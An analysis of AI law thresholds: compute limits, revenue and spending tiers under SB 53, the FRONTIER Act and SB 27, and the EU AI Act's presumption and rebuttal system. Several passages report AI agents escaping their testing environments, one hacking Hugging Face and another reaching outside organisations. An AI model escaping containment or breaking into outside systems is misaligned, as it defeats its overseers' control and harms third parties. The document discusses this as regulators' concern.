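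In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons at greater length. He offers these figures as an illustration, not a measurement. He also notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US order counts compute used after training. But users have to pay for this compute each time they run the model, and they usually rent large amounts of it from a cloud company, which could notice. A user who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids that check.

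### The Claude models below 10²⁶

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

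Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ or fewer operations is not a frontier model, even if it was the most capable model in the world when it was released. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report before deploying it. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above that threshold, so it would still need a safety framework, but the law would not require the framework to cover models that don't exceed it. A competitor that kept every model below the threshold would not be a frontier developer. The laws in New York and Illinois have the same weakness because they use the same threshold.

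Anthropic publishes safety information about its models anyway, so the public has probably lost little so far. The risk is greater with a company that would rather not publish.

These conclusions depend on how Anthropic counted. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), reports that McCandlish, also of Anthropic, clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which covers the later stages SB 53 names. That leaves unclear whether Anthropic included the generation of synthetic data, and how it counted a model built from an earlier one. If a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and then 5 × 10²⁵ to turn it into a successor, the successor's total under SB 53 appears to be 1.1 × 10²⁶. A company that counted only the new work would report less than half of that. The states could fix this cheaply by publishing a standard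 counting method with worked examples.

The disclosure also shows how little outsiders knew. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of AI models, wrote that he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 series. He now thinks several of those models used less than 10²⁶. He suspects that Anthropic's strongest models used more, and that a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match one of them with the latest methods. If he is right, the 10²⁶ threshold still covers the most capable models of 2026, though it may not for long.

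### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute does not measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update the thresholds and use other metrics alongside them. On this view, developers should test and report on models above the threshold, and the results should decide whether they need stronger safeguards. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then have to do some testing and paperwork, but the model would not be banned.

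Unlike a list of dangerous capabilities, a compute threshold can also cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this argument and adds that a threshold lets a government act before a dangerous training run is complete. The argument works only for dangers that tend to appear in large models first.

If a compute threshold is only a first filter, it can acceptably catch too many models, since later tests can identify the harmless ones. Missing dangerous models is much harder to excuse, because nobody has to test models below the threshold. Efficiency gains and distillation cause such misses by reducing the compute a dangerous model needs, so a threshold of 10²⁶ is harder to defend as a filter than one of 10²⁵.

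In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to the basic functions of a large model.

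He was right that small models can be dangerous, as the biological design tools show, but that justifies adding rules for those models rather than exempting large ones. His point about settings is stronger for harms such as unfair hiring decisions than for mass casualties, since people can misuse a general model in any setting. His objection is persuasive against basing heavy duties on size alone. That was a reasonable worry about SB 1047, because the bill included a duty of care for developers.

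A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposed much lighter duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, includes the legislature's acknowledgement that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September 2026 he ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The recommendations that followed in November include baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These standards would address his objection about small models.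 They would be proportionate only if they cost very little to meet, because nearly all the companies they cover make models that could not cause a catastrophe.

### Moving the line

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change SB 53's definitions. It must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can tell early and easily whether they meet a training compute threshold, but outsiders cannot easily verify how much compute they used.

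The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general use regulations to adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of Parliament. That is a better arrangement for a number that may be out of date within 15 months, though it gives officials a good deal of control over who has to comply.

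More models pass a fixed compute threshold as companies spend more on computing, which is a reason to raise it. But algorithms are also improving, so dangerous abilities appear in models trained with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favours keeping the law focused on the frontier and says that the law's value depends partly on updating the definition. However, raising California's threshold to 10²⁷ operations would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

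Anthropic's draft federal bill would set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said that leading models use about 100 times as much compute as the proposed threshold, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Kaplan's figures suggest that some of the models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the threshold. Sacks's claim about the number of companies is better supported, since a threshold that covers 100 to 300 models by 2028 will cover some small developers.

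Several proposals would replace the fixed number or add to it:

- **A moving line.** A law could cover models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's median projection has 11 notable models in that range in 2030, a manageable number. But a dangerous model would drop out of the law when someone trained a much larger one, and developers would need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs.
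- **Equivalent performance.** An early version of SB 1047 also covered models expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model of 2024. At a sixfold yearly gain, that would include models trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026. This keeps up with better algorithms, but it would by now cover many models that are ordinary by current standards.
- **A minimum cost.** The final version of SB 1047 replaced the performance test with the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. If the price of computing halved, a model that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million and no longer be covered. The change protected small companies and made the problem of efficient models worse.
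- **Prediction error.** In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on their models' prediction error, and pass each limit only when they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms lower this error, so they would show up in the measure. Kaplan supports work on shared measures, but notes that the error is measured before reinforcement learning and so says nothing about what that stage adds.

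Legislators can also combine a low compute threshold with a second condition. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). This would cover a rich company's efficient models and exempt most start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that built an equally dangerous model for much less.

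## The size of the developer as a test

Unlike a compute threshold, which applies to a particular model, SB 27's spending condition applies to the company. Several laws now combine the two approaches, using compute to define frontier models and the developer's size to determine how heavy its duties are. California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same figure.

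According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, New York's RAISE Act originally applied only if a model's computing had cost at least $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. In March 2026 legislators replaced both provisions with California's wording.

Revenue is much easier to check than training compute because companies already keep audited accounts. SB 53 counts a developer's revenue from any source and adds that of its affiliates, which the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines as those controlling, controlled by or under common control with the developer. A laboratory owned by a search company therefore counts as large as soon as it trains a frontier model, while an independent laboratory with an identical model may not.

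The revenue test is also slow. If a start-up releases a very capable model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December, the start-up does not count as a large developer under SB 53 until January 2028.

Research spending usually comes before revenue, so a test based on it can cover a developer sooner. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules for the largest developers. Its example thresholds would cover any company with annual revenue of around $100 million or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion.

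### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending together. A company enters the lowest tier when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The higher tiers depend on totals for the past 36 months, including affiliates. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The table follows the text the U.S. House of Representatives received in July 2026.

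| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it; register, name major owners and pay a fee; summarise the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months |
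| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months; respond to each report within 14 days; undergo extra assessments if the regulator requires them |

Because the totals cover three years, the large tier begins at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, and the very large tier at about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. Companies' totals are to be recalculated on the first day of every month, which allows less bunching than a single date in December would.

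The biggest difference is between the large and very large tiers. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promised, so a company with a mediocre framework can pass. A very large developer's verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares this to the difference between checking that a student has answered the essay question and judging the argument. He thinks it is efficient to save the more laborious work for the biggest companies. The federal minimum requirements should limit how weak a large developer's framework can be, though officials would still have to write those requirements.

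The lowest tier covers more developers than it did in the sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft set a revenue threshold even for basic frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. Under the July text, a company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model has to publish reports even if it is small.

The federal and state tests can classify the same developer differently. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years counts as large in California but falls in the lowest federal tier. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years counts as large under the federal bill but not in California.

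The Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53 among the laws the clause targets. If the Act displaced SB 53, the developer with $600 million in revenue would no longer have to publish a safety framework, because no federal duty would replace the state one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to displacing state law in this way, though it prefers the bill to the June draft.

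The thresholds and duties could still change before Congress votes on the bill. In August, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### Why regulate companies

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A law that applied only at release would not have covered such an incident.

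Many of the relevant precautions also apply across the whole company. The same security team may guard the weights of every model, and the same executives may decide which staff can use unreleased models. A regulator that assessed models one at a time would have to re-examine these arrangements for each one, and might still miss a danger that arises when several models work together on the company's research.

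Company-based rules also avoid some arguments about how to count models. A developer may build a model from an earlier one, train it on another model's answers and sell it in five versions. If the duties fall on the developer, it matters much less whether that counts as one model or five. Spending also has an advantage over compute as a measure, because it includes the research that makes models more efficient. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains in capability, and a company that finds them has to pay researchers and run many experiments, even if its final training run is fairly small.

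A size test can spare small companies as well. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that tying coverage to large research investments leaves smaller innovators free to build technology. The fixed costs of compliance are hardest on companies with little money. A $5 million annual audit would equal about 30% of the revenue of a company that had only just entered the Act's large tier, but 1.5% of its AI development spending. Spending is the better guide to what a young laboratory can afford, since investors may be covering most of its costs.

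The existing laws capture only some of these advantages, because each still starts with a compute threshold. Like SB 53, the July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even at a company in the highest tier. A law that regulated companies more fully would require the framework to cover any of a developer's models that might pose a catastrophic risk, regardless of training compute.

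Enforcing company-based rules also depends on knowing what happens inside the company, and employees often know first. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July text lets members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence, and an employee could presumably do so too. But a company that ignores its own framework may break the law for months without causing an incident to report.

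### Wealth is a poor measure of danger

The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on money, although its sponsors call it "risk-based". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised California to consider how well a definition tracks risk, how well it resists circumvention, and how clear and flexible it is. Revenue is a very clear measure, but it tracks risk badly, because a company can earn billions from harmless products and a dangerous model may earn nothing.

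Requiring both revenue and spending makes this worse. King points out that a laboratory could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything and still not count as very large. It would not count as large either, because that tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue, so it would have only the basic duties. It would have to publish a report when it deployed a model, but it might never publish one if it kept its models for internal use. This is a serious gap in a bill that otherwise covers internal use at some length.

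King would put a developer in the very large tier if it passed either threshold. That would cover the laboratory, but also a supermarket chain with $5 billion in revenue that had trained one mediocre model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Few such companies exist today, but more will as computing gets cheaper. Using spending alone for both tiers would be simpler, and would cover the laboratory while leaving the supermarket chain in a lower tier.

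Spending is harder to measure than revenue, though. The July text counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether the company treats it as a running cost or an investment. A company that uses the same chips to train models and to serve customers would have to divide their cost between the two, and it might choose a split that favors it. Because security and evaluation count, a company that spends more on safety also moves slightly closer to a heavier tier. Legislators could leave those two items out with little downside.

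The definition of affiliates also needs work. Read literally, the July text counts an affiliate only if control runs through an intermediary, so a parent that owned a laboratory directly might not count. SB 53's definition has no such limit. The difference is probably a drafting mistake, but it could put a laboratory in a lower tier when its parent earns most of the revenue.

The regulator must review the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years. It must aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill only lets the regulator raise the thresholds. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 36 in two years.

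King wants the regulator to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold. He would also let a model qualify by its scores on tests chosen by the Commerce Department. The second proposal would do more to address the problem of small developers, because a high score could bring a company under the law no matter how much it had spent.

### Models that fall behind the frontier

A law can also define the frontier by comparison with other models. For example, it could cover any model no more than a year behind the state of the art. One way to apply this is to cover any model that performs at least as well as the best model of a year earlier.

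Such a definition never needs a new number, and it suits duties meant to reveal unfamiliar dangers. Toner and Fist preferred to focus on the cutting edge for a similar reason. But a model can leave the category without becoming any safer. In this invented example, a test measures general capability, the best score rises by 10 points a year, and models that score at least 95 can help a novice build a biological weapon.

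| January | Best model | Lowest score covered | Dangerous models not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 90 | None |
| 2027 | 110 | 100 | From 95 to just below 100 |
| 2028 | 120 | 110 | From 95 to just below 110 |

A model that scored 100 in January 2026 was the best in the world. The law stops covering it soon after January 2027, although it can still give a novice the same help. A developer that releases a new model with a score of 105 in January 2028 has no duties, even though that model would have beaten every other two years earlier. Companies that stay far enough behind the leaders could keep releasing dangerous models indefinitely, with or without open weights.

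Some dangers fade as a model ages. If defenders use a model to find flaws in their software and repair them, an attacker with the same model a year later will find fewer. Biological defences improve much more slowly, since developing a new vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment may take years. A relative definition therefore makes more sense for reporting duties than for safeguards against biological misuse.

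Legislators could add a rule that a model stays covered until the regulator finds that it no longer poses a significant risk. They would also need to cover new models that match it, or another developer could release an equivalent model without taking on any duties.

Developers may also struggle to tell whether a relative definition applies to them, because a competitor may be secretly using the best model internally. If secret models count toward the standard, nobody outside those companies can calculate it. If only released models count, the standard stops rising whenever the leading companies delay their releases.

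The same problems affect relative tests for companies. A law might cover every developer that spends at least a tenth as much as the biggest spender. This test would adjust for inflation and the growth of the industry, but a developer could cease to be covered because a competitor had doubled its budget.

### Three developers

These three invented developers show how the tests work:

- **A rich retailer with weak models** has annual revenue of $40 billion and spends $400 million a year on AI. It has trained one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is two years behind the best.
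- **A start-up with a strong model** has annual revenue of $5 million and spends $150 million a year. It trained its model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model is four months behind the best and very good at cyberattacks.
- **A foreign, state-backed laboratory** has annual revenue of $20 million and spends $700 million a year. It trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and published the weights. The model is eight months behind the best.

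If the annual figures have been steady for three years, and leaving aside whether American courts could reach the foreign laboratory, the results are:

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | SB 27 | Within a year of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Large | Large | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Foreign laboratory | Basic duties | Large | Not covered | Covered |

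SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act place heavier duties on the retailer than on the start-up, although the start-up's model is much more dangerous. This mistake is tolerable because the retailer can afford an annual audit. SB 27 avoids it by setting a threshold of $1 billion of spending in a single year. Under King's either-or test, the retailer would move up to the very large tier and need a licensed verifier for a model that probably could not cause a catastrophe.

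The start-up is the more worrying case. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would put it in the lowest tier of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, but it would still only have to file reports. It would be better to keep the size tests for expensive company-wide duties and let evidence of a dangerous capability override them. The start-up would then have to secure the model's weights and restrict its use for cyberattacks, whatever the company's revenue. If the start-up could not afford to test the model, the government could run the tests or share the cost, since testing also protects people who are not the company's customers.

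The foreign laboratory's tier under the FRONTIER Act depends on who pays for its computers. The July text counts amounts that a developer and its affiliates pay or incur. If the laboratory's government lent it a data centre for free and its own spending fell to $300 million a year, its three-year total would be $900 million and it would drop to the lowest tier. Legislators could close this gap by counting donated computing at its market price.

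Even the right tier may have little effect on a laboratory with no offices, staff or bank accounts in the United States. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which may well cover a foreign developer whose model weights Americans can download, but collecting a fine from it would be difficult. An American cloud company that hosts the model might be easier to regulate, but the Act's tiers would give it no duties for the model because they apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model themselves.

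## Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, models above a compute threshold are only presumed to belong in the strictest tier. The developer's right to rebut this presumption could remove models that the threshold wrongly includes, and the power of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to designate smaller models could add those it wrongly leaves out.

The Act's strictest tier is for general-purpose AI models (its term for foundation models) with systemic risk. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes the opening of the definition of systemic risk, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.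 It must also be able to spread widely through products other companies build on the models.

The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, so it is much broader than "catastrophic risk" in the US state laws. A model that manipulated millions of voters could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone.

### How a model enters the top tier

1. A model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
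2. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
3. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notice may therefore be due before training ends.
4. With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the argument is too weak, the Commission must reject it and the model stays in the tier.
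5. The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a rebuttal should rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer with a dangerous model therefore has a weak case, even if its filters are excellent.

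The EU's test would classify the three hypothetical developers from the previous section better than the US laws do. The start-up trained its model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would be in the top tier despite its small revenue. The foreign laboratory would also be in the top tier if it made its weights available in the EU. The retailer would start in that tier, but its model is two years behind the best, so it might well persuade the Commission to remove it.

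For models below the threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with the number of parameters, training data and compute. Other criteria include test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission has said in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore qualify if it were very good at working through long tasks alone.

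A model's reach is a poorer guide to its risk to public safety. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model used mostly to draft invoices could meet that threshold, while one skilled at designing pathogens might have only 200 such users. The Commission also cannot use the annex to designate a narrow biological model, because only general-purpose models are eligible.

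### Who has to prove what

The presumption matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is near a capability threshold. Above the compute threshold, an inconclusive test leaves a model in the tier because the developer has to persuade the Commission. Below it, the same result will usually leave a model out because the Commission needs grounds to designate it. Two models with identical inconclusive results could therefore have very different duties if one took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the other 0.9 × 10²⁵. Clear evidence can still override the compute threshold.

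Rebuttal is also likely to work better than designation. A developer above the threshold has test results and a good reason to submit them, while the developer of a dangerous model below it has a reason to withhold its results. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, regardless of compute. But without the presumption, the developer judges for itself whether its model matches the most advanced ones. If it decides that the model doesn't, the Commission may learn otherwise only from a whistleblower, a competitor or the Scientific Panel.

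The Commission has the power to add official benchmarks, which would make that judgement easier to check. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but a dangerous model can fall behind those models without becoming safer. Its developer could then argue that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, and that any remaining danger is not "systemic" because the Act ties that word to such capabilities. Officials might answer that the model still matches capabilities once recorded in a leading model, but a court could disagree. It would be safer for the Commission to say in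 its guidelines that it will reject a rebuttal if the model may still provide serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, however old the model is.

Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well the procedure works. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish developers' arguments or its reasons for accepting them. A reader could see that a model was missing from the list without learning why. Short public summaries of both would fix this and show other developers what evidence is good enough.

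Rebuttals also take up officials' time. About 40 of the 140 staff in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, work on AI safety, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports. If 60 new models a year exceeded the threshold, developers contested the classification of half of them, and each rebuttal occupied two officials for two months, the work would take ten person-years annually. That is a quarter of the safety staff's capacity, and much of it would go to the least dangerous models in the tier.

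Raising the threshold would reduce this work. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the threshold as outdated. At the end of July, the threshold in the Act's text was still 10²⁵.

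A threshold of 10²⁶ would remove the presumption for the start-up and for most of the Claude models released in 2026. A quick rebuttal procedure for clearly weak models would save much of the same effort without exempting efficient frontier models.

### The duties in each tier

Developers of all general-purpose models have some duties, and those in the top tier have more:

| All general-purpose models | Added for systemic risk |
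|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Adopt a policy on complying with copyright law | Report serious incidents |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Protect the model against theft and misuse |

The duties that apply to all models do little to prevent a catastrophe. They mostly serve other purposes, such as helping authors learn whether a company has used their work. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

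Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can release them without official approval, but they must assess the risks themselves, and the Commission can intervene if they do it badly. This fits the EU courts' reluctance to let governments demand prior approval where a later check would be enough.

### How the Code of Practice scales the work

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives few details. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, fills in many of them. Most leading Western AI companies have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance another way.

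The Code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must assess for every model in the top tier:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. The cyber category includes attacks that a person directs, which California's SB 53 largely omits. The Code requires Anthropic and OpenAI to assess manipulation, for which their main policies had set no threshold.

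For each named risk, the developer defines its own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and defined at least partly by what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer then explains how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, including a safety margin for error. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

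For cyberattacks, a developer might put a model in tier 1 if it can exploit known flaws in old software, in tier 2 if it can find new flaws with an expert's guidance, and in tier 3 if it can attack well-defended systems alone. A tier 1 model might need only ordinary filters. For a tier 2 model, the developer might check customers' identities and test more often for tier 3 abilities. The developer would then take more precautions with more dangerous models, even among those that the Act puts in the same category.

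The developer can make this scale too lenient. If the highest biological tier starts at thousands of deaths, a model that could help kill 200 people may seem acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Developers would have to disclose their choices but could still make them as they liked.

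In defence of the Code, no regulator in 2025 knew enough to write one good set of tiers for every company, and fixed levels written then might already be out of date. The Commission can also reject a weak set of tiers, because signing the Code doesn't remove the duty in the Act. But it will struggle to do this consistently without a common scale. It could start by setting minimum tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where companies have the most experience, and let companies set their own tiers for manipulation for now.

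Developers have fewer obligations for a model that resembles one already judged safe. The earlier model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know it well. The new model must raise no materially different danger, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and include no changes likely to increase the risk. The developer may then skip the outside evaluation for that risk and need not publish a summary of its report on the model. This saves a lot of work on small updates, but tiny increases could add up over a series of them. Comparing each new model with the original safe one, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would prevent that.

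The Code also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms (generally those with fewer than 250 staff under EU law) and for somewhat larger ones. It is reasonable to let these firms write shorter documents and get help from the AI Office, but not to let them run weaker tests, since a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

Other parts of the Code concern how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to decide who owns each risk, who oversees it, who provides support and monitoring, and who checks that the system works. The analysis uses the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter of which favours the reading that makes a rule effective. A small laboratory could probably give one person several of these jobs, but letting the person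 who owns a risk be the only one to check it would defeat the purpose.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if the dialogues are not enough.

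*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company that earns €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, while a start-up that earns €5 million could owe up to three times its annual revenue. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, but the start-up still faces the greater threat relative to its size, which partly offsets the Code's lighter treatment of small companies.

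The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

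On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Models still in testing

The planned investigations may depend on whether the Act applies to a model before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then.

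The Commission maintains that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. According to Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), experts have no clear consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, which relies on concepts such as placing something on the market.

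The Commission's best argument that the Act can cover unreleased models is the notification rule. A developer may have to give notice before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act covered only released models. The duty to assess risks would also be much weaker if a company could wait until the day of release to begin.

The plain wording of the exemption favours the companies. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a deliberate trial outside the laboratory better than an accidental escape.

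The answer may depend on what happened to the model afterwards. If the company later sold it in the EU, the Commission could treat the escape as evidence that the company had assessed the model's risks badly. If the company deleted it, the exemption would be much harder to overcome. Keeping the model for the company's own research would fall between these two cases. One of the Act's recitals would free purely internal uses from the duties on models if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but breaking into another organisation's systems might well affect someone's rights.

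The EU could end the uncertainty by keeping the exemption for ordinary research and stating that it does not cover the containment of models above the compute threshold. This would barely affect university laboratories, since very few could afford to train such a model.

### Objections from industry and safety advocates

Industry groups argue that the rules slow innovation and make companies spend on lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi notes that some advanced models might reach European customers a few weeks later than others. The delay matters because a hospital or software company may lose useful help in the meantime, but it seems reasonable if it allows proper checks on a model that could enable a mass-casualty attack. The objection is stronger for models that exceed the threshold but are far from the frontier, and a fast rebuttal procedure would answer most of it.

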